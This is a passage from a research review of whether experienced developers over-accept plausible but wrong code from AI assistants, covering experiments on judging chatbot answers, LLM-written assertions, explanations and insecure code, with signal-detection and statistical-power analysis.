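# Do experienced developers over-trust plausible but wrong AI answers and patches?

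## What over-trust is and what experience could change

AI coding assistants use large language models to write, explain and repair software in response to requests in ordinary language. Developers ask them questions, copy their code and review whole changes they have prepared. Developers must then decide whether to use the output, some of which is wrong in ways that a quick reading does not reveal. People naturally expect experienced developers to catch errors that beginners miss, and researchers have examined that expectation through experiments, workplace records and surveys of people ranging from first-year students to engineers with decades of paid work.

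A task from one of the best-known experiments shows the difficulty in a few lines. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, asked participants for a Python function that takes a file path and opens the file, but only if the file lies inside a directory called "/safedir". One participant asked the assistant for a function that opens a file, then added the restriction and asked again. The assistant returned a function that gives back nothing when the path does not start with "/safedir", and the participant accepted it. In outline, such a function looks like this:

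```python
def open_safe(path):
    if not path.startswith("/safedir"):
        return None
    return open(path)
```

The check reads well and rejects "/etc/passwd", which lies outside the directory, but it accepts "/safedir/../etc/passwd" because that path begins with the right characters. In a file path, ".." means "go up one level", so the operating system enters "/safedir", goes back up and opens the forbidden file. A safe version first works out where the path really leads, following every ".." and every symbolic link (a file that points to another location), and only then compares the result with the permitted directory. The assistant's answers typically skipped that step, and participants with the assistant solved the task securely less often than those without it.

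A similar fault has reached released software. MITRE's *CVE-2025-54794* (2025), an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, records that versions of the coding tool Claude Code before 0.2.111 compared the beginnings of paths instead of resolved paths. An attacker could therefore escape a permitted directory, such as "/safedir", into one whose name began with the same characters, such as "/safedir-old". The entry is evidence that this mistake can survive in a commercial product, but it is not evidence about AI output because it does not identify who or what wrote the faulty code.

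The "/safedir" function is *plausible but wrong* because it reads well and runs but is insecure. Accepting it is *over-acceptance*, which is a behaviour. *Over-trust* is a belief that an AI output is right or safe, held more strongly than the output's quality warrants. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) also distinguishes reliance, which is a behaviour, from trust, which is a psychological state, and adds that the relation between them is not linear. For example, a developer with a deadline may merge code she doubts, while another may feel sure of a wrong answer but discard it because it does not fit the project's style.

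According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), researchers treat well-calibrated trust and appropriate reliance as separate concepts but mostly measure both by how often people follow the AI. Perry and colleagues did better by logging what participants copied and also asking how secure participants thought their answers were.

### Why passing tests does not settle the matter

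The developer who receives the "/safedir" function might test it by requesting "/safedir/notes.txt", which returns the file, and "/etc/passwd", which returns nothing. Both tests would pass, as would a hundred more of the same two kinds. The fault shows only on an input she did not think of, and anyone who did think of it would probably have written the function differently.

Researchers who study automatic repair have faced this problem for more than a decade. Their systems generate patches, which are code changes meant to remove a fault, and use tests to choose among them. In *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) use "plausible" to mean that a patch passes a specified set of tests. A correct patch must make the software behave as intended across its whole range of use, and any finite set of tests covers only part of that range. *Decided or Open?*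 (2026) states that a failed test shows a patch is wrong, while a pass shows little.

*Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a case from Django, a widely used web framework. The developers' tests for one fix checked only the output of escape(). No test exercised urlize(), which depends on that output when it processes web addresses. A patch could therefore fix the visible symptom, omit the necessary downstream change, and still pass every test.

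The case comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that pairs real issue reports with tests that people had judged fair. The project *SWE-ABS* wrote stronger tests for it. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that these rejected 19.78 per cent of the previously passing patches from the 30 best AI agents. *SWE-ABS* (2026) manually examined 100 patches that had passed the old tests but failed the new ones. The logic was wrong in 47 of them, and another 35 handled the main case but missed edge cases, which is roughly what the "/safedir" function does.

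But stronger tests can be faulty too. A separate inspection in *SWE-ABS* found that 53 of the benchmark's 500 tasks had new tests that required details of one particular fix. Shen and colleagues rechecked the labels of 60 supposedly wrong patches and reversed eight. After that correction, they counted 55 patches as wrong, but for 32 of these the issue report may not require what the failing test checks. A developer who accepts such a patch has arguably made no mistake. Any figure for over-acceptance therefore depends on someone's judgement of which outputs were wrong.

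### Three claims about experience

"Experience does not protect developers" can mean three things, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The *frequent-error claim* is that experienced developers often accept wrong AI output. Testing it requires a *false acceptance rate*, which is the number of wrong outputs they accept divided by the number of wrong outputs they see. A study can measure this without including beginners. If 5 per cent of outputs are wrong and developers accept 40 per cent of those, then 2 outputs in every 100 are accepted errors. The 40 per cent rate can't be calculated from a workplace record that counts only accepted errors, because the record omits the wrong outputs that developers rejected.

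The *equal-error claim* is that experienced developers accept wrong output about as often as less experienced ones. Testing it requires both groups to judge the same outputs, or outputs of equal difficulty. The frequent-error claim can be true even if this one is false. For example, if beginners accept 60 per cent of wrong outputs and experienced developers accept 30 per cent, experience helps a lot but still leaves a serious problem.

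The *equal-harm claim* is that having an assistant worsens experienced developers' results as much as it worsens those of others. Testing this requires four groups: more and less experienced people, each with and without the assistant. If beginners write insecure code in 50 per cent of tasks without the assistant and 70 per cent with it, and experienced developers go from 20 to 40 per cent, the harm is equal, at 20 percentage points, although the error rates differ. If experienced developers instead went from 30 to 70 per cent, both groups would have the same error rate with the assistant, but the harm to the experienced group would be twice as large. Statisticians call the difference between the two changes an *interaction*. Its size depends somewhat on the scale. In odds, which logistic regression uses, the change from 50 to 70 per cent is a factor of 2.3 and the change from 20 to 40 per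 cent is a factor of 2.7.

A regression that includes experience only as a separate term does not test whether the assistant's effect varies with experience. Perry and colleagues entered access to the assistant, years of programming, student status and a past security class as separate terms, so their model estimates a single effect of the assistant for all participants.

### Telling right from wrong, and leaning towards yes

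A false acceptance rate mixes two things that experience might change in different ways. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a signal from noise, separates them. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applied it to people who oversee AI, and *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) used it to analyse how people take AI advice.

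Let H be the share of correct outputs that a reviewer accepts and F the false acceptance rate. Let z be the inverse of the normal distribution function, which turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve: z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is about 1.28 and z(0.1) is about −1.28. Then

- sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- response bias: c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

A higher d′ means the reviewer is better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and zero means no better than chance. A negative c means the reviewer leans towards accepting answers, right or wrong, and a positive c means the reviewer leans towards rejecting them. Four invented reviewers illustrate both measures.

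| Reviewer | Accepts correct outputs (H) | Accepts wrong outputs (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50% | 1.28 | −0.64 |
| B | 74% | 26% | 1.29 | 0.00 |
| C | 90% | 20% | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| D | 50% | 50% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

B accepts about half as many wrong outputs as A, but has practically the same ability to tell wrong outputs from correct ones. B applies a stricter standard, and so also rejects more good code. C is better than A at telling the two apart. D does no better than chance, yet has exactly the same false acceptance rate as A. An experiment that shows people only wrong outputs measures F but not H, so it cannot distinguish A from D.

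Bias is the only one of the two measures that resembles trust. Trust is an attitude towards the source that a person has before reading a particular output, and it lowers the amount of evidence they demand before accepting that output. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) accordingly ties trust to how far people move their cut-off point in response to a system's output. Sensitivity depends on what someone can find in the code. A developer who has never learned what ".." does to a path check would accept the "/safedir" function just as readily from a colleague or a textbook. Her error comes from a gap in knowledge, and telling her to trust AI less would mostly make her reject more code at random.

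The resemblance is loose, though. People also lean towards yes because rejecting an output takes time, or because most of the outputs they see are right, which makes the leaning sensible. Berger and colleagues show that when the AI is more accurate than the person, a bias towards accepting improves the joint result. So we can't call a negative c over-trust until we have compared it with the quality of the outputs. Trust can also lower d′, because people who follow automated advice instead of doing their own checking, a tendency psychologists call automation bias, read less closely and notice less.

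Berger and colleagues also estimated both measures from ten datasets on medical images, fake videos, news headlines and similar material, none of it code. They found no systematic differences in either measure between people who did the task well unaided and people who did it badly. This is a reason not to assume that skill protects against over-trust. However, their rates count only cases where the person had formed an opinion before the AI disagreed, and a developer reading a finished patch often has no prior answer.

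### What "experienced" means

Experience could raise sensitivity, because developers learn how path checks go wrong. It could also shift bias in either direction: developers who have cleaned up after bad code may demand more evidence before accepting an answer or patch, while those who have had good results from an assistant for a year may demand less. Which of these effects a study can detect depends on how it measures experience. Researchers use at least four measures almost interchangeably: years of programming, paid employment, familiarity with the topic, and self-rated skill.

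Years of experience, paid employment and knowledge of a specific task are different things. Someone can write web pages for fifteen years without encountering a path traversal attack, which a student may know about from a recent security course. Paid employment is also a broad category. *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (Määttä, Arif and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 163 software professionals in Finland, including designers, product managers and chief executives as well as people who program all day. Knowledge of the specific task seems most likely to protect against a specific fault, but researchers use this measure least. *Synthesizing Research on Programmers' Mental Models of Programs, Tasks and Concepts* (2022) found 63 studies that took experience into account, of which ten looked at experience with the specific task.

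Peitek, Mucke and colleagues (2023), in *Correlates of Programmer Efficacy and Their Link to Experience*, compared common measures of experience with performance. They asked 37 programmers to read up to 32 short pieces of Java and work out what each would return for a given input, then scored them by correct answers per minute. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, that score correlated at 0.15 with years of programming, 0.14 with years of professional programming and 0.04 with years of Java. It correlated at 0.59 with how people rated themselves against their peers. Among those who programmed for a living, it correlated at 0.47 with weekly hours of code review and 0.06 with weekly hours of programming.

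I find that last pair of results striking, but the sample was small, 27 of the 37 participants were students, and reading short algorithms quickly is quite different from spotting a security hole in a large system. Self-ratings also don't always predict performance so well. *Using Students as Experimental Subjects in Software Engineering Research* (2015) reviews experiments in which groups formed from students' self-estimates performed differently, and one in which self-assessed expertise had no correlation with effectiveness. *Towards a Theory of Software Development Expertise* (2018) adds that years of experience correlate with self-rated expertise in some groups of developers but not in others.

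Skill may even make developers more likely to miss some errors. In the experiment by Peitek and colleagues, the faster and more accurate programmers skipped more of the code, looking at only 69 per cent of its elements on average. Peitek and colleagues also cite earlier work in which experts missed obvious syntax errors that novices consistently noticed. Skipping is efficient when code does what it appears to do, but plausible but wrong code doesn't.

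### Why a missing difference proves little

Studies of AI assistance often report that experience made "no significant difference". Small studies would often report this even if experience helped a great deal, but readers easily mistake it for the claim that experienced and less experienced developers make errors equally often.

If less experienced developers really accept 50 per cent of wrong outputs and experienced ones 30 per cent, a study that shows one wrong output to each of 15 people per group has about a one in five chance of detecting the gap with the usual two-sided test at the 5 per cent level. An 80 per cent chance would require about 93 people per group. If 7 of the 15 less experienced people and 5 of the 15 experienced ones accepted the output in the small study, the observed gap would be 13 percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence interval would run from experienced developers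 accepting wrong outputs roughly 21 points more often to accepting them 48 points less often. That result would be compatible with experience protecting strongly, having no effect or being some disadvantage.

Collecting more judgements per person helps less than the raw count suggests, because one person's judgements resemble each other. If 15 people judge ten outputs each and the correlation within a person is 0.2, the 150 judgements carry about as much information as 54 independent ones. Testing the equal-harm claim takes even more people. Detecting an interaction of 20 points, with error rates in the same range, requires about 190 people in each of four groups, roughly four times the total for the simple comparison. A study that finds a significant harm among students but not among a handful of professionals does not show that professionals are safe, because the group of professionals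 may be too small to reveal the same harm.

To support a claim of equality, a researcher has to say in advance how large a difference would matter and then show that the data rule it out. Shen and colleagues did this for AI reviewers, not people, testing whether Claude Opus 5.5 accepted at most 15 percentage points more wrong patches at medium effort than at high effort. The difference was 1.8 points, with an interval from −6.5 to 10.8, which is within the margin. Two smaller models failed the same test, which leaves open whether lower effort increases their acceptance of wrong patches by more than 15 points. Comparing separate groups of people requires many participants. If both groups truly accept 40 per cent of wrong outputs, a researcher needs about 168 people in each for an 80 per cent chance of ruling out a 15-point advantage for the experienced group.

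## Judging chatbot answers and generated assertions

The most direct way to test for over-acceptance is to show people AI output, some of it wrong, and ask them whether it is right. Participants do not have to write anything, so researchers can determine in advance which outputs are wrong and give everyone comparable material.

### ChatGPT's answers in early 2023

The best-known experiment of this kind is in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* by Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024). They put 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, to the free version of ChatGPT. They then checked each reply against the accepted human answer, documentation and tutorials, and found at least one error in 52 per cent of the replies. That figure is now out of date because it describes the GPT-3.5 model of early 2023. When Kabir and colleagues gave 21 of the failed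 questions to the newer GPT-4, it answered six correctly.

Many of the errors were hard to see. Only 2 per cent of the code errors were syntax errors, which a computer reports at once, while 48 per cent were logic errors. Other replies answered the wrong question. One person wrote that the file upload area of a web page was not working. The accepted answer was to add an identifier to the input field. ChatGPT's reply covered file paths and the browser's rules for requests between websites, which can cause upload problems but did not cause this one.

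Kabir and colleagues then asked 12 people to judge answers to eight of the questions, five of which ChatGPT had answered wrongly. For each question, participants saw ChatGPT's answer and the accepted human answer in the same format, rated both for correctness on a five-point scale and chose the one they preferred. They could search the web and run code, but could not open Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. Each had 20 minutes and completed between four and five questions on average, which left a little over four minutes to read each question, check both answers and rate them.

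Participants missed wrong answers 39.34 per cent of the time. They preferred the human answer about two times in three, and rated human answers as more correct, at 4.41 out of 5 against 3.21 for ChatGPT's. In the 34.82 per cent of cases where they preferred ChatGPT's answer, it was wrong 77.27 per cent of the time. Of the 12 participants, seven were graduate students, four were undergraduates and only one was an engineer in industry.

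Of the ChatGPT answers that participants picked, 77 per cent were wrong. Picking its answers at random would have given about 62 per cent, because ChatGPT was wrong on five of the eight questions. If 77.27 per cent stands for 17 out of 22, the smallest whole numbers that give it, the difference could easily be chance. The result is still worrying, because the figure should have been well below 62 per cent if participants were choosing on correctness. They would then have picked ChatGPT's answer mainly when it was right.

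The percentages are hard to reconstruct. Kabir and colleagues collected 56 pairs of ratings, but 34.82 per cent of 56 is 19.5, which can't be a count of preferences. The smallest whole numbers that give 39.34 per cent are 24 out of 61, but participants rated only 56 ChatGPT answers. Perhaps the percentages are averages across participants who judged different numbers of questions. Kabir and colleagues do not say so, nor do they say which ratings on the five-point scale counted as a miss. The study therefore supports a figure no more precise than "roughly two in five".

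Its evidence on experience is even weaker. Kabir and colleagues tested whether missed errors were related to self-rated familiarity with the topic, not to years of programming or paid work, and found no significant relation. Participants could also skip questions on unfamiliar topics, so the comparison may have excluded the cases where unfamiliarity mattered most. If participants saw the eight questions about equally often, only about 35 judgements concerned wrong answers. A test on so few would usually miss even a 20-point gap, as in the earlier power example. Half of the 12 participants blamed a lack of expertise for the errors they missed, and seven blamed ChatGPT's logical, thorough and readable explanations.

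The study is evidence that students with a few years of programming experience often miss errors, even when they can run the code. We cannot tell whether they were bad at spotting errors or just inclined to accept answers, because Kabir and colleagues do not report how often participants rejected correct answers.

### Assertions that look right

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) measured both accuracy and confidence. Its participants were also a more relevant group, since 57 of the 86 Python programmers (66.3 per cent) were professional developers.

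An *assertion* is a line of code that raises an error if a given condition is false. Developers use assertions in tests, for example to check a function's result. Some researchers hope that an AI could write assertions about a program and that developers could review those instead of the whole program, since a single line takes less time to read. That plan depends on developers noticing when an assertion is wrong.

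One function in the experiment takes two lists and returns the elements they share, sorted and without repeats. A language model had written this assertion about it, in which `l1` and `l2` are the lists and `ret` is the function's result:

```python
assert ret == sorted([value for value in l1
                      if value in l2 and ret.count(value) == 1])
```

The final condition fails to guard against repeats, though it looks as if it does, because it counts how often a value occurs in the result, while the repeats are in the first list. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1]. The assertion keeps both 1s from the first list, because each is in the second list and 1 occurs once in the result. It then compares [1] with [1, 1] and raises an error on a correct result. Only 10 per cent of the participants who saw this assertion recognised it as wrong, while 92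 per cent of those who saw a correct assertion about the same function recognised it as right.

Kaufman and colleagues used 26 such functions, each with one correct and one incorrect assertion. They counted an assertion as correct if it never raised an error on a valid result, so a correct assertion could still miss some faults. Participants rated completeness separately. Each participant judged ten assertions in an online survey, on the understanding that the function worked. Kaufman and colleagues report 737 responses, although 86 people judging ten assertions each would give 860, and they do not explain the gap.

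Participants recognised 73.9 per cent of the correct assertions and 49.0 per cent of the incorrect ones. Their confidence averaged about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 and did not differ significantly between right and wrong judgements. They took an average of 123.0 seconds when they rejected an incorrect assertion and 97.1 seconds when they accepted one. For correct assertions, the time was about the same whether they judged them rightly or not.

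A follow-up study suggests how people spent the extra seconds. Ten other people judged five assertions each while thinking aloud. They called an assertion wrong 29 times, and in 18 of those cases they worked through an example on which it failed. In 14 of the 18, they already suspected a fault and used the example to confirm it. Few people, then, seem to look for a counterexample, such as a list with a repeated value, unless something in the code has already bothered them. One participant who found nothing wrong explained, "I can't think of how I'm not right."

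### How much a review of this quality filters out

Participants accepted 73.9 per cent of correct assertions and 51.0 per cent of incorrect ones. From these pooled percentages, we calculate a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.62 and a bias (c) of about −0.33, which Kaufman and colleagues do not report. Participants did better than chance and leaned towards accepting, but both figures are only about half those of reviewer A in the earlier table. Pooling people who apply different standards usually makes d′ look somewhat lower than it is for a typical individual.

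The participants' low sensitivity affected their accuracy more than their lean towards accepting assertions did. A reviewer with the same d′ and no lean would accept 62 per cent of correct assertions and 38 per cent of incorrect ones. With equal numbers of each, that reviewer would be right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent at the participants' actual rates. Greater suspicion would therefore have left their overall accuracy almost unchanged.

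The results of such a review also depend on how many assertions are wrong before it starts. About half were wrong in the experiment, which is probably a higher share than most developers encounter. The table applies the same acceptance rates to other proportions of wrong assertions.

| Wrong before review | Wrong among those accepted | Correct among those rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.1% | 82.7% |
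| 25% | 18.7% | 61.5% |
| 50% | 40.8% | 34.8% |

If 10 per cent of assertions are wrong, review lowers the error rate among accepted assertions to about 7.1 per cent. A low error rate among accepted outputs can therefore come mostly from the AI and only a little from the reviewer. Developers would also reject about a quarter of the good assertions, and most of what they rejected would be fine. Their decisions to accept or reject would be right 71 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for someone who accepted everything without reading it. Review may still be worthwhile, since one bad assertion may do far more harm than several unnecessary rejections. The table assumes that people would keep the same acceptance rates when errors became rarer, which the experiment did not test.

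### Was it trust in the AI?

Kaufman and colleagues offer two explanations for the asymmetry. Developers may be biased towards accepting what an AI has written, or it may be harder to see that a logical statement is false than to confirm that it is true. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because it had no human-written assertions for comparison, and people might have accepted half of a colleague's wrong assertions too.

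The results for individual functions give a partial answer. Kaufman and colleagues chose five functions for the follow-up study and published how the main group had done on each. Restated as acceptance rates, the results are:

| Function | Accepted the correct assertion | Accepted the incorrect assertion |
|---|---|---|
| `common` (the shared-elements example) | 92.3% | 90.0% |
| `has_close_elements` | 76.9% | 82.4% |
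| `match_parens` | 18.2% | 17.6% |
| `choose_num` | 61.1% | 40.0% |
| `any_int` | 82.4% | 25.0% |

Participants accepted nearly every assertion for `common` and rejected nearly every one for `match_parens`, without usefully distinguishing correct assertions from incorrect ones in either case. Trust in the AI should push judgements the same way for every function, so such a large difference more likely comes from how the code reads. For four of the five assertions that at least three quarters of the main group had judged correctly, the ten people who thought aloud could compare the assertion with the function's description clause by clause. Several noticed, for instance, that the incorrect assertion for `any_int` left out the requirement that the inputs be integers.

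The five functions are not typical, since three had the largest gaps between the two assertions and two had the smallest. Each percentage also comes from only about 14 people. Developers could still have a modest general tendency to accept AI output. But much of the over-acceptance in this experiment looks like the "/safedir" case, where the developer's error comes from overlooking something rather than from trust.

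### Explanations raise confidence more reliably than accuracy

AI systems usually present code with an explanation, which many people expect to help them catch mistakes. Kaufman and colleagues preregistered the same prediction. They showed some assertions without a comment and others with one of four kinds of comment: an exact description, one that added a condition, one that left a condition out, and one that did both. For the shared-elements function, the comment with an omission described a sorted list of elements from both inputs but left out the requirement to remove duplicates.

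Comments did not improve accuracy overall, and even exact comments brought no significant gain over having none. People spent longer on assertions with comments, about 115 seconds with an exact comment against 94 with none, so they evidently read them. Incomplete comments did the most harm. Participants who saw one were right 54.3 per cent of the time, against 62.7 per cent for those with no comment, yet they were more confident (4.25 against 3.99). The evidence for the rise in confidence is stronger than the evidence for the drop in accuracy. For accuracy, Kaufman and colleagues report a significant difference only between incomplete and exact comments (p = 0.037, not corrected for multiple comparisons), and they describe the gap between incomplete comments and none as anecdotal.

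An omission is probably the hardest fault to notice in an explanation, because every statement in the explanation is true. The reader matches each part of the comment to the code, thinks the two agree, and may never check what else the code does.

*Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026) studied explanations of an AI's advice on whether to accept a code change. Of the 34 participants recruited online, 16 reported working as developers and eight were students. Each reviewed nine real changes to a public collection of Python algorithms. For three changes, participants saw only the AI's recommendation to accept or reject. For another three, they also saw a list of reasons. For the remaining three, they saw the recommendation, the reasons and detailed explanations attached to particular pieces of code.

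| What participants saw | Trust in the system (out of 5) | Agreed with the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.41 | 66.7% |
| With reasons | 3.77 | 89.2% |
| With reasons and detailed explanations | 3.99 | 77.5% |

People said they trusted the system with detailed explanations most, but they most often followed the one with a plain list of reasons. After correction for multiple comparisons, only two differences remain significant. Compared with a bare recommendation, detailed explanations raised trust and reasons alone raised agreement. The dip in agreement from 89 to 77 per cent may therefore be due to chance. A fault in the shuffling also made some changes appear more often with one kind of explanation than another.

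If the dip is real, participants' written reasons suggest why it happened. Everyone who expressed doubt about the AI's reasoning had seen the detailed explanations. One participant overruled the recommendation because they thought the explanation contradicted it. This was a mistake, since the AI's recommendation in this experiment always matched the project's actual decision. The study therefore measured how explanations affect the acceptance of good advice. For over-trust, the important question is whether the same details would help people overrule bad advice or persuade them to accept it. Gao and colleagues leave that to future work.

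### Did experienced people judge better?

Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that developer experience, Python expertise, practice in writing assertions or use of language models predicted accuracy. They conclude that programmers of all experience levels might benefit from help with assertions. That conclusion is fair, but the result is weaker evidence than it seems for the claim that experienced and inexperienced programmers make errors equally often.

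Overall accuracy can hide a difference in over-acceptance. As the earlier calculation showed, a group that accepted 38 per cent of wrong assertions could have nearly the same accuracy as one that accepted 51 per cent, if the first group also rejected more correct assertions. Testing the equal-error claim requires comparing the groups on the wrong assertions alone.

Such a comparison would also have been imprecise. Each person judged about four incorrect assertions. If the 57 professionals and the 29 others had accepted the same share, the 95 per cent interval for the difference would run about 14 percentage points either way, assuming judgements within a person correlated at 0.2 as in the earlier example. The experience analysis was also exploratory, and the paper reports no effect sizes for it.

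The participants' mean age was 27.1 and the oldest was 42, so the study provides little evidence about engineers with decades of practice. The functions were short and self-contained, taken from a code-generation benchmark. Much of what senior developers know is about large systems and past failures, and that knowledge would have been of little use on these functions.

The claim that professionals often accept wrong assertions has better support. Kaufman and colleagues do not give a separate rate for professionals, but the pooled rate of 51 per cent implies a minimum. If everyone judged about the same number of wrong assertions, the professionals must have accepted about 26 per cent of theirs even if the 29 others accepted all of theirs. The professionals' true rate is surely higher, because the others are unlikely to have accepted every one. Frequent over-acceptance is therefore well supported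 for professional developers in their twenties and thirties reading unfamiliar assertions in a survey.

The follow-up results suggest that experience or care might help. The ten people who thought aloud judged 39 of 50 assertions correctly (78 per cent). The main group's results on the same five functions, weighted to the same mix of three incorrect and two correct assertions per person, would give about 56 per cent. Nine of the ten had programmed for more than five years, and seven were professionals. But they were also explaining their reasoning to a researcher, and every assertion came with an exact comment. Ten people are too few to separate these causes, though having to justify each judgement probably made some difference. When the ten participants relied partly or wholly on intuition, they were wrong in seven of 12 cases.

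*Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (Li, Treude and Turel, 2025) reports a larger experiment on expertise and the adoption of AI code. The 173 participants were all programmers, about 46 per cent of them IT professionals and 30.5 per cent students. Each worked alone on a JavaScript problem, then received a ChatGPT solution, with or without comments, which they could use to revise their own. Li and colleagues measured adoption by how closely the final code resembled ChatGPT's. They combined years of programming, self-rated skill and familiarity with the specific topic into a single expertise score.

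Comments increased adoption, raising the similarity score by 0.336. Expertise had no significant effect on adoption or on the effect of comments. Li and colleagues conclude that comments work regardless of expertise, but this is uncertain because the estimate of how expertise changes their effect is imprecise. The coefficient was −0.015, and its p-value implies a 95 per cent interval from roughly −0.32 to 0.29. If one unit is a standard deviation of expertise, as is usual for scores of this kind, comments might have had almost no effect on people one unit above average, or nearly twice the average effect. Half the participants had three years of programming experience or less, so the upper end of the expertise scale was not very high.

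All the solutions in that experiment were also correct, so participants made no error by copying them and experts had no flaws to find. Li and colleagues suggest testing whether people with more expertise become more selective when the AI's code contains errors.

*Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025) found that experience helped programmers deal with wrong AI answers. In its experiment, programmers repaired faulty programs with or without GPT-4o mini, a small model of the time. A proof tool checked whether each fix met the program's specification, which is stronger evidence of correctness than passing tests. On most measures, programmers without the model did as well or better. Programmers who knew the language well could use the model to reach a fix faster, and complete novices got some help with simple bugs. When the model gave confident but invented answers, experts could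 often recognise and ignore them, while novices were at serious risk of failing the task.

This result counts against the equal-error claim, although it comes from a small sample and an outdated model. It also bears on something the other experiments could not test, because expertise here meant command of the language people were working in, which is much closer to knowledge of the specific task than years of programming are. These experts were also trying to make a program work, and a suggestion that does not help with the bug at hand is easier to dismiss than a tidy assertion in a survey.

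## Writing security-sensitive code with an assistant

Someone fixing a bug soon finds out when a bad suggestion hasn't helped, because the bug is still there. A security flaw like the one in the "/safedir" function gives no such signal. Several research teams have asked people to write security-sensitive code and then checked it for flaws. Unlike the judgement experiments, most of these studies included a group that worked without an assistant, so they can show whether the assistant made people's code worse.

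### Two early experiments, mostly with students

Perry and colleagues used a version of Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model of 2022. After exclusions, 33 participants had the assistant and 14 did not. Everyone could search the web and had up to two hours. The model is long obsolete, so the results don't reflect the quality of current AI code, but they still show what people did with output that was often insecure. The table gives the share of each group whose solution was fully secure on the five tasks analyzed.

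| Task | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files only inside "/safedir" (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Turn a number into text (C) | 21% | 14% |

The signing task used ECDSA, a common method for proving who sent a message. Standard ECDSA needs a new secret random number for every signature, and anyone who can predict that number can work out the signing key. The usual mistake was using a weak source of random numbers that came with the library the assistant had picked. One participant received an answer that lacked an import statement, worked out from the error message which library to import, wrote some tests that passed, and submitted the code. The tests could not have caught the flaw, because a signature made with a predictable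 number is still valid.

In the database task, 36 per cent of participants with the assistant wrote code open to *SQL injection*, compared with 7 per cent of those without it. This attack is possible when a program builds a database command by joining fixed text to whatever a user types. The user can then enter part of a command instead of, say, a name, and the database will run it. Sending the user's text separately from the command prevents this.

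These gaps rest on few people. The signing figures are one person out of 33 and three out of 14, and the injection figures are 12 out of 33 and one out of 14. Perry and colleagues report p-values of 0.039 and 0.041 for the two differences, but Fisher's exact test, which suits such small counts better, gives about 0.07 for each. When they combined all five tasks in one regression, the effect of the assistant had a p-value of 0.056. In the five separate regressions, no effect of the assistant remained significant after their correction for multiple tests. The assistant probably did make these participants' code less secure, since the results of four of the five tasks point that way, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's reputation suggests.

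Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Lost at C*, found no comparable harm. They gave 58 people, 56 of them students, two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping list program in C, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves. Half the participants saw suggestions from a smaller Codex model as they typed. Three researchers read every submission together.

Sandoval and colleagues decided in advance to call the assistant acceptable if it raised the rate of security bugs by no more than a tenth. If the unassisted group had 20 severe bugs in a given amount of code, the assisted group could have up to 22. The data ruled out a larger increase in severe bugs. However, a third of the submissions did not compile, and the amount of extra risk that is tolerable is a matter of judgement.

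The participants still accepted bad suggestions. One second-year student accepted a function that writes an item's description into a limited block of memory without checking that it fits. This is one of the most dangerous flaws a C program can have, and the function still passed the basic tests. But 63 per cent of the bugs in the assisted group's code were in parts that people had written themselves, and 36 per cent were in suggestions they had accepted. An assistant that makes memory errors does less harm to students who already make many without it. The C task in the experiment by Perry and colleagues fits this interpretation, since it was the only task on which the assistant did no clear harm. It was also the only one on which nobody copied the assistant's output directly, partly because the model kept producing code in other languages.

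### Seven professionals among 47

Neither experiment provides much evidence about experienced developers. Sandoval and colleagues did not set out to study them. Perry and colleagues recruited mostly students: 66 per cent of their participants were undergraduates, 19 per cent were graduate students and 15 per cent, or seven people, were professionals. If the two-to-one assignment held among the professionals, about five had the assistant and two did not. The regression estimates a single effect of the assistant for all participants, so it does not test the claim that the assistant does equal harm at every level of experience, and seven professionals would have been far too few to test it anyway.

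The regression gives weak evidence that people with more years of programming wrote safer code. The coefficient in the combined model is +1.73 (p = 0.059), which multiplies the odds of a secure answer by about 5.6 for each unit of experience. That unit can't be a year, because the odds would then grow more than thirtyfold in two years. Perry and colleagues do not state the scale. If one unit spans the range from the least to the most experienced participant, the factor of 5.6 covers more than 40 years of programming and depends heavily on the two people who had programmed for that long.

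The coefficient for not being a student has the opposite sign (−0.82, p = 0.11). Non-students mostly also have more years of programming, and with few of them in the model, the two effects are hard to separate. In the signing task, the estimate for non-students has a standard error of about 40 million. This usually means that everyone in the group had the same result, and the sign of the estimate suggests that none of them produced a secure answer.

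The evidence is a little clearer for security knowledge. Participants who had never taken a security class wrote less secure code (−0.65, p = 0.049), a difference about as large as the estimated effect of the assistant (−0.63). Participants with security experience copied 9 per cent of the assistant's outputs in the encryption task, compared with 22 per cent for those without, and 7 per cent compared with 25 per cent in the database task. In the other three tasks, the two groups copied at about the same rate. These figures cover all outputs, good and bad, so the lower rates could reflect greater suspicion or a better ability to spot flaws.

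Perry and colleagues conclude that assistants may give "inexperienced users" a false sense of security. They studied mostly inexperienced users, and their experiment offers almost no evidence about whether experienced users are also affected, although readers sometimes infer that they are not.

### Professionals with a tool that suggests insecure code

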